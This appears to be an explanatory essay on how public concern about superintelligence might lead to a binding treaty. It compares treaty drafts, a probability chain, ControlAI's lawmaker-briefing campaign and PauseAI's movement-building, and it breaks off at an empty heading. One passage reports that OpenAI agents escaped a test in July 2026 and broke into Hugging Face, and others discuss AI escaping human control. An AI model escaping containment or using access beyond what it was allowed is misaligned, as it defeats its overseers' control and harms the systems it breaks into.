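# Theories of change for turning public concern about advanced AI into binding international agreements

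## The steps from public concern to a treaty in force

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and some politicians have urged states to limit or halt the development of the most capable AI systems by treaty. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which several companies are trying to build. Some in the field believe that such a system could escape human control and kill all or nearly all humans, a danger known as extinction risk. The likelihood of this is disputed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

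Three public appeals brought concern about advanced AI to a wide audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it did not propose any specific action. The third appeal, published in October 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that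 it can be done safely.

The March 2023 letter was addressed first to companies, which could have met its request on their own. Only states can establish a worldwide prohibition, and a state that fears its rivals will want them bound too.

### What such a treaty might contain

The most detailed draft agreement so far comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to be fatal. Its first article bars parties from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances toward it. Because nobody can say in advance which system would be superintelligent, the draft limits training, the process by which a model acquires its abilities. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The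 draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers already exceed the upper limit; training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

Verification depends on monitoring chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move within 120 days to a declared site open to inspectors. The draft sets the limit there because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so clusters left outside the declared sites would be too slow to matter much. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit they dislike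 having to do. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the thresholds would no longer cover it.

Under the draft, a party that suspects another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The inspection would need consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, on the draft's provision for "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A state could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large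 chip clusters as it withdrew.

Nobody expects states to sign all this at once. An appendix sketches six stages, which its drafters present as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

- a joint American and Chinese declaration on responsible development, with early research on verification
- secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures, and advance notice of large training runs
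- negotiation of the limits themselves, with trials of the verification methods
- the formal agreement
- work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous
- its eventual development under safe conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder design, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would also set a compute threshold but would let development above it continue under audit. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would examine a model at intervals during training. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that the work paused. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used.

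The choice between an immediate ban and a halt triggered by evidence of danger depends on how far the tests for danger can be trusted. Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing is immature, and they quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The MIRI group considers this reason enough to stop early. The conditional treaty seems more politically realistic because it requires nobody to give up anything until an inspector finds a danger. But its trigger depends on institutions that may not detect the danger in time, and China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote. The proposals they reviewed also set very different thresholds for starting regulation, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

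### Six links

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an activity is expected to bring about a final goal, and the assumption behind each step. The term comes from programme evaluation. *Theory of Change*, Patricia Rogers's 2014 guide for UNICEF, gives the simplest form as a row of boxes running from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impacts. For a campaign on AI, the number of legislators it briefs is an output. A parliamentary debate that follows is an intermediate outcome, a result that anyone can observe before the goal is reached. The goal is the treaty, and the step from debate to treaty assumes that legislators who speak up can move their government. *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, by Coffman and Beer, applies the same idea to campaigns for policy change, where intermediate outcomes are often the only results an evaluator can assess for years.

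Groups that want an AI treaty have different starting points. ControlAI, a campaign group, starts by telling the public and lawmakers directly about extinction risk. Others start from an organised movement, or from harms that people already feel. This section compares them using six links between public concern and a treaty in force.

| Link | What would show that it holds | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
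| People become aware | Many people name loss of control or extinction as a risk of AI without a prompt | Agreement with a statement that a pollster reads out |
| The issue becomes a priority for voters and legislators | Voters rank AI among the issues that decide their vote; legislators give it debates and bills | Large majorities for "regulation" in general |
| A government adopts a position | A head of government or foreign ministry states that it seeks binding limits | A minister's expression of worry |
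| The decisive states negotiate | American and Chinese delegations have instructions to draft binding limits | An exchange of views, such as the AI dialogue the two countries agreed in September 2026 |
| A binding text is agreed | States adopt a text with legal obligations and open it for signature | A declaration or a voluntary pledge |
| States ratify and comply | Enough ratifications arrive, the treaty enters into force, and inspectors find the limits kept | A signing ceremony |

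The step from the first link to the second is easy to overlook. Someone may sincerely believe that AI could end humanity and still base their vote on rents and hospitals. Political scientists use the word "salience" for how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues. A poll can measure people's opinions on an issue without measuring its salience.

The fourth link names the United States and China because both treaty proposals do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. Smaller states could agree a binding treaty among themselves much earlier, but on these estimates it would not stop the development that worries its supporters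 unless the United States and China joined.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Negotiators first settle the text of a treaty. A state that signs it declares that it intends to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but in most cases the treaty's obligations do not yet apply to it. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after domestic approval. In the United States, that approval requires two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 support. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force, which requires the number of ratifications set in its text.

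The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the one international treaty devoted to AI, shows how slow the later steps can be. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, called it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing. The European Parliament first had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves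 EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Under the Council of Europe's rule for entry into force, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three Council member states, and three months must then pass. The European Union is not a member state, so it cannot count towards the three. Even if four governments, including three member states, had ratified together in mid-October 2026, the convention would not have bound anyone before February 2027. The convention covers how people use AI, so it would not affect the race to build more capable systems.

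Other rules are either regional or voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding law within the Union and places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The OECD's principles of 2019, UNESCO's recommendation of 2021 and the G7's code of conduct of 2023 create no legal obligations. Governments and companies can adopt voluntary commitments quickly and drop them just as quickly. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review still prefer to start with voluntary measures, because they think a treaty is out of reach for now and expect declarations and shared norms to make one easier to reach later. MIRI's staged plan similarly begins with a joint declaration.

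Even a binding treaty has no world police force to enforce it, and most arms treaties let a party leave. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. The sixth link therefore has to include compliance as well as ratification.

A campaign could succeed at every step and still finish too late. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arsenals, was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks and did not enter into force until 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. At the same pace, talks that opened in 2026 would produce a treaty in force in 2038. The forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite for AI that can automate AI research have median dates between 2028 and 2033. START is only one case, though, and an unusually troubled one.

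### Two negotiations at once

A leader negotiating a treaty has to satisfy both the foreign government and the people at home who can refuse to ratify it. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He called the set of all agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

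The same amount of public concern can help or wreck a treaty negotiation, depending on what people fear. Suppose that two countries, A and B, are negotiating how many inspections a year each must accept. A's legislature distrusts B and will not ratify a treaty with fewer than 10. B's leadership fears for its military secrets and will accept no more than 15. The two countries can therefore agree on any number from 10 to 15. If the public in A becomes more afraid that B will cheat, the legislature may insist on 20, and then no deal is possible even though both leaders want one. If the public instead becomes more afraid of the technology itself, whoever builds it, the legislature may settle for 8, which widens the range of possible deals.

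Ratification in Putnam's sense need not involve a vote. In China, the people who can block an agreement are mainly in the party leadership, the ministries and the armed forces, and no opposition party can win an election by promising a treaty. Pressure from voters can therefore explain at most why the United States would agree. A theory of change that relies on it also needs a reason for China to agree, such as fear of the same danger, advice from Chinese scientists, or an American offer worth accepting.

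### What a chain of six links comes to

Suppose that each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7^6 ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 per cent. These figures are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Raising a single link to 90 per cent brings the result to 0.7^5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15. So a great success at one point, say a campaign that makes awareness of the risk nearly universal, adds only three percentage points to the chance of a treaty.

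It matters a good deal which link improves. If negotiation between the decisive states has a 10 per cent chance of success and the other five links stay at 70 per cent, the overall chance of success is 1.7 per cent. Raising awareness from 70 to 90 per cent increases that to 2.2 per cent, whereas raising negotiation from 10 to 30 per cent increases it to 5 per cent. Campaigners who choose the link that is easiest to improve may therefore raise the overall chance less than they would by working on another.

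In practice, however, the links are not independent. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or near miss that draws public and official attention, could strengthen several of them at the same time. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents. Suppose the world is equally likely to be alarmed or calm, and each link has a 90 per cent chance of holding in the alarmed world and a 50 per cent chance in the calm one. Each link's average chance is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all six hold is now the average of 0.9^6 and 0.5^6, about 27 per cent, which is more than twice the earlier figure.

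What brings about one step can also make a later step less likely. News that persuades the public that AI is dangerous may persuade a defence ministry that AI is powerful and that its country must have it first. The remedy, so far as there is one, is to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened and how they happened. Multiplying the probabilities is sound only if they are estimated this way rather than separately.

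There may also be more than one route to a treaty. Officials might come to want one because of what their own intelligence services or safety institutes tell them, with the public hardly involved, and a campaign could skip a link that the table lists as necessary. Two fully separate routes, each with a 12 per cent chance of success, would give a 22 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But the routes in this debate mostly converge on the same later links. If two routes differ in their first three links and share the last three (negotiation, text, and ratification with compliance), and each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 19 per cent. Adding more routes of the same kind could never raise that above 34 per cent, the chance that all three shared links hold.

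## The case for telling the public and lawmakers directly about extinction risk

ControlAI, the campaign group that warns the public and lawmakers directly about extinction risk, started work in October 2023 and had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an appeal to donors from 2026, explain how they expect these warnings to lead to a treaty. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence; Andrea Miotti is ControlAI's chief executive.)

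A few parts of a government's executive branch negotiate its security treaties. Advocates of direct communication argue that the officials there seldom take a bold position on their own and pursue it to the end. These officials respond to many social pressures at once, including conversations with colleagues, advisers and family, the news, questions from legislators, and polls that hint at the next election's result. On this account, a ban on superintelligence becomes a national priority only when enough of these pressures push officials toward it.

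An international ban would require widespread awareness of extinction risk. The ban would slow the improvement of general-purpose AI, and countries that joined would give up economic and military advantages. They would also have to reward or pressure countries that stayed out. Miotti and colleagues think officials will accept these drawbacks only if the demand comes from all sides, and will ignore a demand from one small faction.

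Public awareness also has to be about extinction in particular. People who believe that superintelligence would kill them have a reason to hold out for a ban, while people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes in its first year but has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024, and it counts staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. Miotti and colleagues see the environmental movement as a warning. In their view, it won enormous attention but took on so many causes that it came to oppose nuclear power, which would have cut emissions. Message experiments can test whether a narrow message persuades people better than a broad one.

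### Awareness as the bottleneck

Miotti and colleagues call basic awareness "the primary bottleneck" to a ban. When they wrote, ControlAI had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. They report that in most of these meetings, the lawmaker was hearing extinction risk explained for the first time. Most of the lawmakers also had not heard of the one-sentence statement of 2023.

Miotti and colleagues blame the experts for this. Many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction privately but do not talk about it in public, and the companies soften their language. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When an American senator asked whether he had meant jobs, Altman did not correct him and talked about employment. Miotti and colleagues find that ordinary people readily see the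 danger in building something very powerful that nobody understands or can control.

Most lawmakers had probably never had such a conversation, but ignorance of the risk is a bottleneck only if it is what holds governments back. To show that it is, one would need to see governments change their position once they and their voters knew about the risk. Britain is the best place to look, because ControlAI has worked there longest.

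### The expectation of little opposition

Political campaigns in the United States are expensive because each side has to match the other's spending. Miotti and colleagues give figures of about $400 million for abortion and $185 million for marijuana legalisation in 2024, and $220 million for Proposition 22, a Californian ballot measure on the status of gig workers. They expect to need far less because "approximately no one wants to die from ASI". Extinction would kill rich and poor, left and right, Americans and Chinese, so they expect little conflict between parties or countries. They describe their budget of $50 million a year as at least ten times smaller than those of other major campaigns, but by their own figures it is between about a quarter and an eighth the size.

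The argument works for people who accept that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, does not, and California Insider quotes him as saying that attempts to slow AI down "will cost lives". Someone who thinks the danger is small and the benefits are large has good reason to fight a ban, however much they want to live. Even people who accept the danger can disagree about who should make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

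This approach already faces some organised resistance. When ControlAI's list of British supporters passed 100 in late 2025, Miotti complained that AI companies were lobbying the British and American governments to stall, according to CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025). Partisan attacks followed in September 2026, after Bernie Sanders, a left-wing American senator, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) portrayed the idea as a socialist import from Britain and attacked ControlAI over its links to Jaan Tallinn, a funder who had also invested early in Anthropic.

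Miotti and colleagues predict that such attacks will work poorly on this issue, and one hostile article is not enough to test that prediction. The October 2025 appeal for a prohibition attracted people from both camps, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. But Sanders's partner on the bill in the House of Representatives is Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the progressive caucus, so the bill is easy to present as a left-wing project.

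### From a briefing to a government position

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes two steps that any citizen or organisation can follow. The first is to draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. These include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on AI that automates AI research or hacks computers, and a licensing system for developers of advanced AI. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it would not use a forbidden capability. The second step is to inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, from legislators to civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a public position. Countries would adopt the measures at home and then press for a treaty.

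ControlAI runs this work as a sales funnel, counting how many lawmakers move from each stage to the next and trying to raise each rate. Its staff brief lawmakers and then ask them to sign a public statement. They encourage signatories to speak or write about extinction risk, hoping that enough will do so to bring about a parliamentary debate and eventually government action. Miotti and colleagues like this method because new staff can learn it. A successful book on the subject, by contrast, depends on its writers' talent and can't be produced every week.

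The counts below are all ControlAI's own. They come from the appeal to donors, from Andrea Miotti's progress report (2026), which covers December 2024 to January 2026 with a March update, and from ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, as it stood in August 2026.

| Stage | ControlAI's count |
|---|---|
| Briefings | 279 lawmakers by March 2026; more than 400 by August, in four countries |
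| Signatures | More than 110 British lawmakers by March 2026; more than 125 by August, and more than 30 Canadian ones |
| Public declarations | 21 in Britain, at some point in 2026 |
| Debates and hearings | Two debates in the House of Lords and several Canadian hearings by March 2026 |
| Government action | None |

ControlAI says that more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed in the first three months of its British campaign signed. Over the period to January 2026, the rate was about one in two. This increase counts in the campaign's favour, because the most sympathetic lawmakers would probably accept meetings first, which would make the rate fall over time. It does not show how lawmakers in general would respond, because the lawmakers briefed were those who agreed to meet.

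Far fewer lawmakers reach the later stages. Miotti and colleagues counted 120 signatures and 21 declarations as of the same date, so at most about one supporter in six had spoken out on extinction or on preventing superintelligence after a briefing. ControlAI counts declarations only from lawmakers it had already briefed, which excludes those it never met, but a lawmaker who was already worried might have spoken out without a briefing.

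In Canada, one ControlAI staff member with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. ControlAI says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings at which its staff, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025) confirms that a committee was studying AI and its regulation in November 2025. ControlAI's role in prompting the study is harder to establish, because committees take up subjects for many reasons.

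The American figures so far measure access to lawmakers. In five months, with about one staff member, ControlAI met 18 of the 535 members of Congress in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. Its supporters had sent British and American lawmakers more than 160,000 messages by early 2026 and more than 200,000 by the time of the appeal to donors. About 30,000 people sent them, nearly seven each, partly because an American can write to one representative and two senators. The number of worried constituents is therefore far smaller than the number of messages suggests.

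### What $50 million would buy

With $50 million a year, ControlAI would employ about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. It would also match its British effort in the other G7 countries and the EU institutions, and spend about $16 million on advertising.

Advertisers count impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person. On YouTube a thousand impressions cost about $9 on average, within a range of $3 to $23, so $16 million buys somewhere between 700 million and 5.3 billion. Miotti and colleagues base their cautious estimate for the United States on 800 million. The country has roughly 265 million adults, and

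800 million ÷ 265 million ≈ 3,

so each adult would see an ad about three times. By their own rule of thumb, the average person has to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They would therefore concentrate the ads and show them about 30 times to a tenth of American adults, or 60 times to a twentieth. That could make many people aware, but it is well short of the awareness "throughout society" that their theory requires. At their more hopeful figure of two billion impressions, the average adult would see between seven and eight ads, just enough to remember one message. They are confident of making every American at least somewhat aware only with a budget of $500 million to $1 billion.

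ControlAI also hopes to turn viewers into supporters who write to their representatives. It has 180,000 email subscribers and expects to reach two million supporters within a year on the larger budget. About 2 per cent of subscribers currently act when it emails them an appeal. If that rate held,

2,000,000 × 0.02 = 40,000 messages per appeal,

and 40,000 messages spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives come to about 92 per district.

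The share of supporters who send a message at each appeal, now about 2%, may well fall as the list grows, since people who join early tend to be the keenest. Miotti and colleagues assume only that it will not fall by a factor of ten. If it did, two million supporters would send 4,000 messages per appeal, hardly more than the 3,600 that the present list should produce. ControlAI would also concentrate its effort on a few states. If all two million supporters lived in states with 80 districts between them, each of those representatives would hear from 500 people per appeal at the present rate. Field experiments can show better than these calculations how much such messages influence a legislator.

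### Six barriers and a 10 per cent chance

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving a ban at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million. They say that they arrived at these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", after considering six barriers:

- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
- Its lower estimates, such as the number of ad impressions per dollar, have to be right.
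- The approach has to prove itself at about $50 million a year, and donors have to keep paying if the agreement takes longer than a year.
- The issue has to become one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
- Governments that champion the ban have to act on a correct understanding of the danger, without public debate drifting into confusion.
- The result has to be an international ban that the major powers, including the United States and China, see as serving their interests and try to enforce. Failing that, the countries behind the ban have to be strong enough to deter everyone else.

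If the six barriers were independent and equally hard, an overall chance of 10 per cent would mean ControlAI had about a 68 per cent chance of clearing each one (0.68^6 ≈ 0.10). An overall chance of 30 per cent would require about 82 per cent for each.

However, the barriers are unlikely to be equally hard. The first three concern ControlAI's own growth, its arithmetic and its fundraising. The last combines the final three steps to a treaty, from negotiation to compliance. A 68 per cent chance of completing all three steps means about 88 per cent for each. At 70 per cent each, the combined chance would halve, and the overall estimate would drop from 10 to 5 per cent. Allowing for a coalition that deters outsiders as an alternative would raise the estimate somewhat. Money helps with some barriers much more than others. A tenfold budget buys more advertising and better staff, but it is not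 obvious why it would make the Chinese leadership more willing to sign.

By one measure, low salience looked like less of a barrier after the US elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That result doesn't separate worries about extinction from worries about electricity bills and jobs, which ControlAI's theory treats as very different.

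### What a signature is worth

British lawmakers who sign ControlAI's public *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They praise specialised AI for its use in science and medicine, and warn that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". They ask only that Britain secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

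The 125 lawmakers signed a request for a domestic law. This fits a plan in which countries act at home first, and a modest request is easier to grant. But a lawmaker can sign it without supporting a ban, let alone a treaty, so the signatures can't be counted as votes for prohibition. A government could also satisfy the request with the sort of half-measure that ControlAI warns against.

Some of the signatories could not vote on a British bill. When the list had 120 names, 44 were members of the House of Commons (about 7 per cent of its MPs), 44 were members of the House of Lords, and 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

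Some signatories have gone much further than the statement. In February 2026 Lord Hunt called for an international moratorium, and he said in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should take the lead. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had also signed, worked with ControlAI on an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. It would also commit Britain to working for an international prohibition.

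Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, names five signatories besides Sobel, and four of them had already signed ControlAI's milder statement. So signing a milder statement seems to predict signing a more demanding one, at least among the best-known supporters.

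Lawmakers' signatures on ControlAI's statement have not yet been followed by a change in the government's position. The government told journalists that Sobel's bill was not the right approach, and it also rejected an emergency shutdown power. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Even the domestic law that the original statement's signatories called for had not appeared by then, almost two years after ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers. Signing carries little political risk compared with voting against one's own party, and ControlAI does not measure whether its supporters are prepared to do the latter.

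Other events also make the campaign's effect hard to isolate. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the news alarmed many lawmakers who had never met ControlAI. The shift from a request for regulation to a bill for a ban came two months later. ControlAI can fairly say that its earlier work gave lawmakers a draft to introduce, but the incident may have done more than the briefings to make them want to introduce it.

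In the United States, Sanders and Casar formally introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. ControlAI had advised on it, according to a Turkish report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also pause the training of advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and both versions were still in committee in November. The president had told the United Nations General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he seemed not to know the word's technical meaning and to be using it as a grander name for AI in general. His apparent confusion supports ControlAI's view that leaders are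 ignorant of the issue. But he also refused to "stifle growth" in the same speech, so he objected to a pause partly because of its effect on growth.

### Ignorance or conflicting interests

In the online discussion of ControlAI's plan, one critic argued that dangerous AI development stems from a conflict of interests, whereas the plan treats it as a mistake that people will correct once they understand it. AI increases the power of whoever controls it, he argued, so powerful people will want it. He pointed to Elon Musk, whose worry about extinction led him to help found OpenAI. He added that governments are only dimly aware that AI could be a weapon, and that they will race to build it if campaigners convince them that it could be. He concluded that a movement against AI has to side openly with the public and be strong enough to overrule people at the top.

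A defender of the plan replied that the founders of AI companies are a poor guide to how governments behave. Altman was already an entrepreneur who started companies, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was already an AI researcher, so both did roughly what their careers would have led them to do anyway. Decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk. The defender also argued that an uncontrollable superintelligence would give its builder no power, because it would escape and probably kill everyone, including the builder. The critic was not persuaded and replied that politicians make a career of seeking power.

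The reply is sound if officials come to believe both that AI will be enormously powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. The first claim is much easier to demonstrate. A defence ministry can watch an AI system break into a computer network, while the claim that a future system would escape all control rests on arguments that experts still dispute. An official who accepts only the first claim has a reason to race, so a campaign that half succeeds could do harm. Miotti and colleagues partly concede this when they say that vague awareness can be actively harmful. They rely on a specific message to prevent that harm, and they have argued elsewhere, in a paper on middle powers, that a state which understood the danger would see a ban as in its own interest.

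Ignorance and interest can also combine. A minister who knows nothing about extinction risk may learn about it and then decide that the economy matters more this year. ControlAI says it has briefed the British prime minister's office, though possibly before Burnham took over, and the government still opposes a ban. Miotti and colleagues could answer that officials do not yet feel pressure from enough directions, but that answer would fit almost any refusal. Their fourth barrier suggests a fairer test. If superintelligence became one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and two or three other major countries, with voters naming extinction as their reason, and those governments still declined to seek a ban, then lack of awareness was not the main obstacle.

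## The case for building an organised movement before a crisis comes

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups, has campaigned since 2023 for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. It thinks raising awareness will not be enough. Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians who already believe the warnings fail to act because no voters would reward them for it. They ask readers to imagine an expert from ControlAI briefing a member of the European Parliament and convincing her. But acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and her constituents never write to her about AI, so she goes back to the issues they do write about. If they had been writing to her about AI for six months, the same briefing would have given her something she could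 act on and defend to her colleagues.

That scene is invented, but da Rui and Fournes also report a real remark. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Her request is weak evidence, because a politician who doesn't intend to act loses nothing by asking campaigners for more support. After the same conference Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending its code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. He had no visible public support either, though a suggestion is a small commitment.

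Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A fund manager keeps his clients if he loses money in a year when everyone else does, but is ruined if he is the only one to lose. A politician who warns of extinction from AI before her colleagues do runs a similar risk by standing alone. An organised constituency would make her position look ordinary and therefore less risky to hold.

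### Where this parts from the awareness view

ControlAI also wants officials to feel pressure from voters, but it expects that pressure to follow once enough people understand that superintelligence could kill them. Da Rui and Fournes expect most of those people to worry in private and do nothing unless a group recruits them and gives them a task, and they write that "widespread private concern constitutes virtually no pressure" if it is left unorganised.

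The two views predict different behaviour from legislators who have been briefed but hear nothing from voters. If ignorance is the main obstacle, many of them should take a public position, because the danger is reason enough, whereas if incentives are the main obstacle, they should agree in private and do nothing more. ControlAI's figures fit each prediction in part. Many of the lawmakers it briefed signed its statement, which is more than the imagined member of the European Parliament did, but few went on to speak out. PauseAI would expect that drop, because speaking out exposes a lawmaker more than signing does. The figures cannot show which view is right, because ControlAI's supporters were also sending lawmakers thousands of messages. A cleaner test would be to brief a group of legislators and have constituents write to a randomly chosen half of them.

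PauseAI itself does not always hold the incentives view. A page on its website, also titled *Theory of Change*, describes the core problem among politicians as "a lack of information and a lack of emotional internalization", which is close to ControlAI's diagnosis.

In the discussion below the essay, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed out that the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, although no visible constituency was asking for it. Fournes conceded that it is too strong to say policymakers never act without one. He still argued that a lasting international pause needs a sustained counterforce, because it would constrain both a powerful industry and governments' own hopes of supremacy. He added that another executive could undo an overnight decision just as quickly. Da Rui and Fournes also accept that earlier international moratoria, such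 as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong constituency. They think AI is different because companies and states have so much to gain from continuing to develop it.

The CeSIA commenter also thought that opinion surveys could already show legislators how much support there is, but such surveys seldom measure salience, or how much the issue matters to people. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, agrees with PauseAI that salience is what is lacking. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

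### Five conditions for a pause

PauseAI asks governments for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general systems "until we know how to build them safely". PauseAI used to call this pause "temporary" but dropped the word, because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short. Da Rui and Fournes think such a treaty has five conditions:

- Public support is so visible that leaders gain politically by signing.
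- Enough influential people agree that pausing is the responsible course.
- Several major-power governments want a pause enough to make staying out unattractive.
- A technical and legal framework is ready to use.
- Somebody is able to turn a sudden opening into political action.

They claim that PauseAI can help supply public support, political will among the major powers, and the capacity to use an opening. They leave building expert agreement and drafting policy mainly to others. PauseAI's website also mentions pressuring the few companies that make advanced chips, which would not require a treaty.

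The claim about the major powers is the hardest to believe. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and a separate organisation with three employees, PauseAI US, runs the campaign in the United States. One reader liked PauseAI's strategy but had not donated because of this weakness. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it came from American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that Australia has some influence on both the United States and China, because it is on good terms with the first and trades heavily with the second.

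### Ideas borrowed from the study of movements

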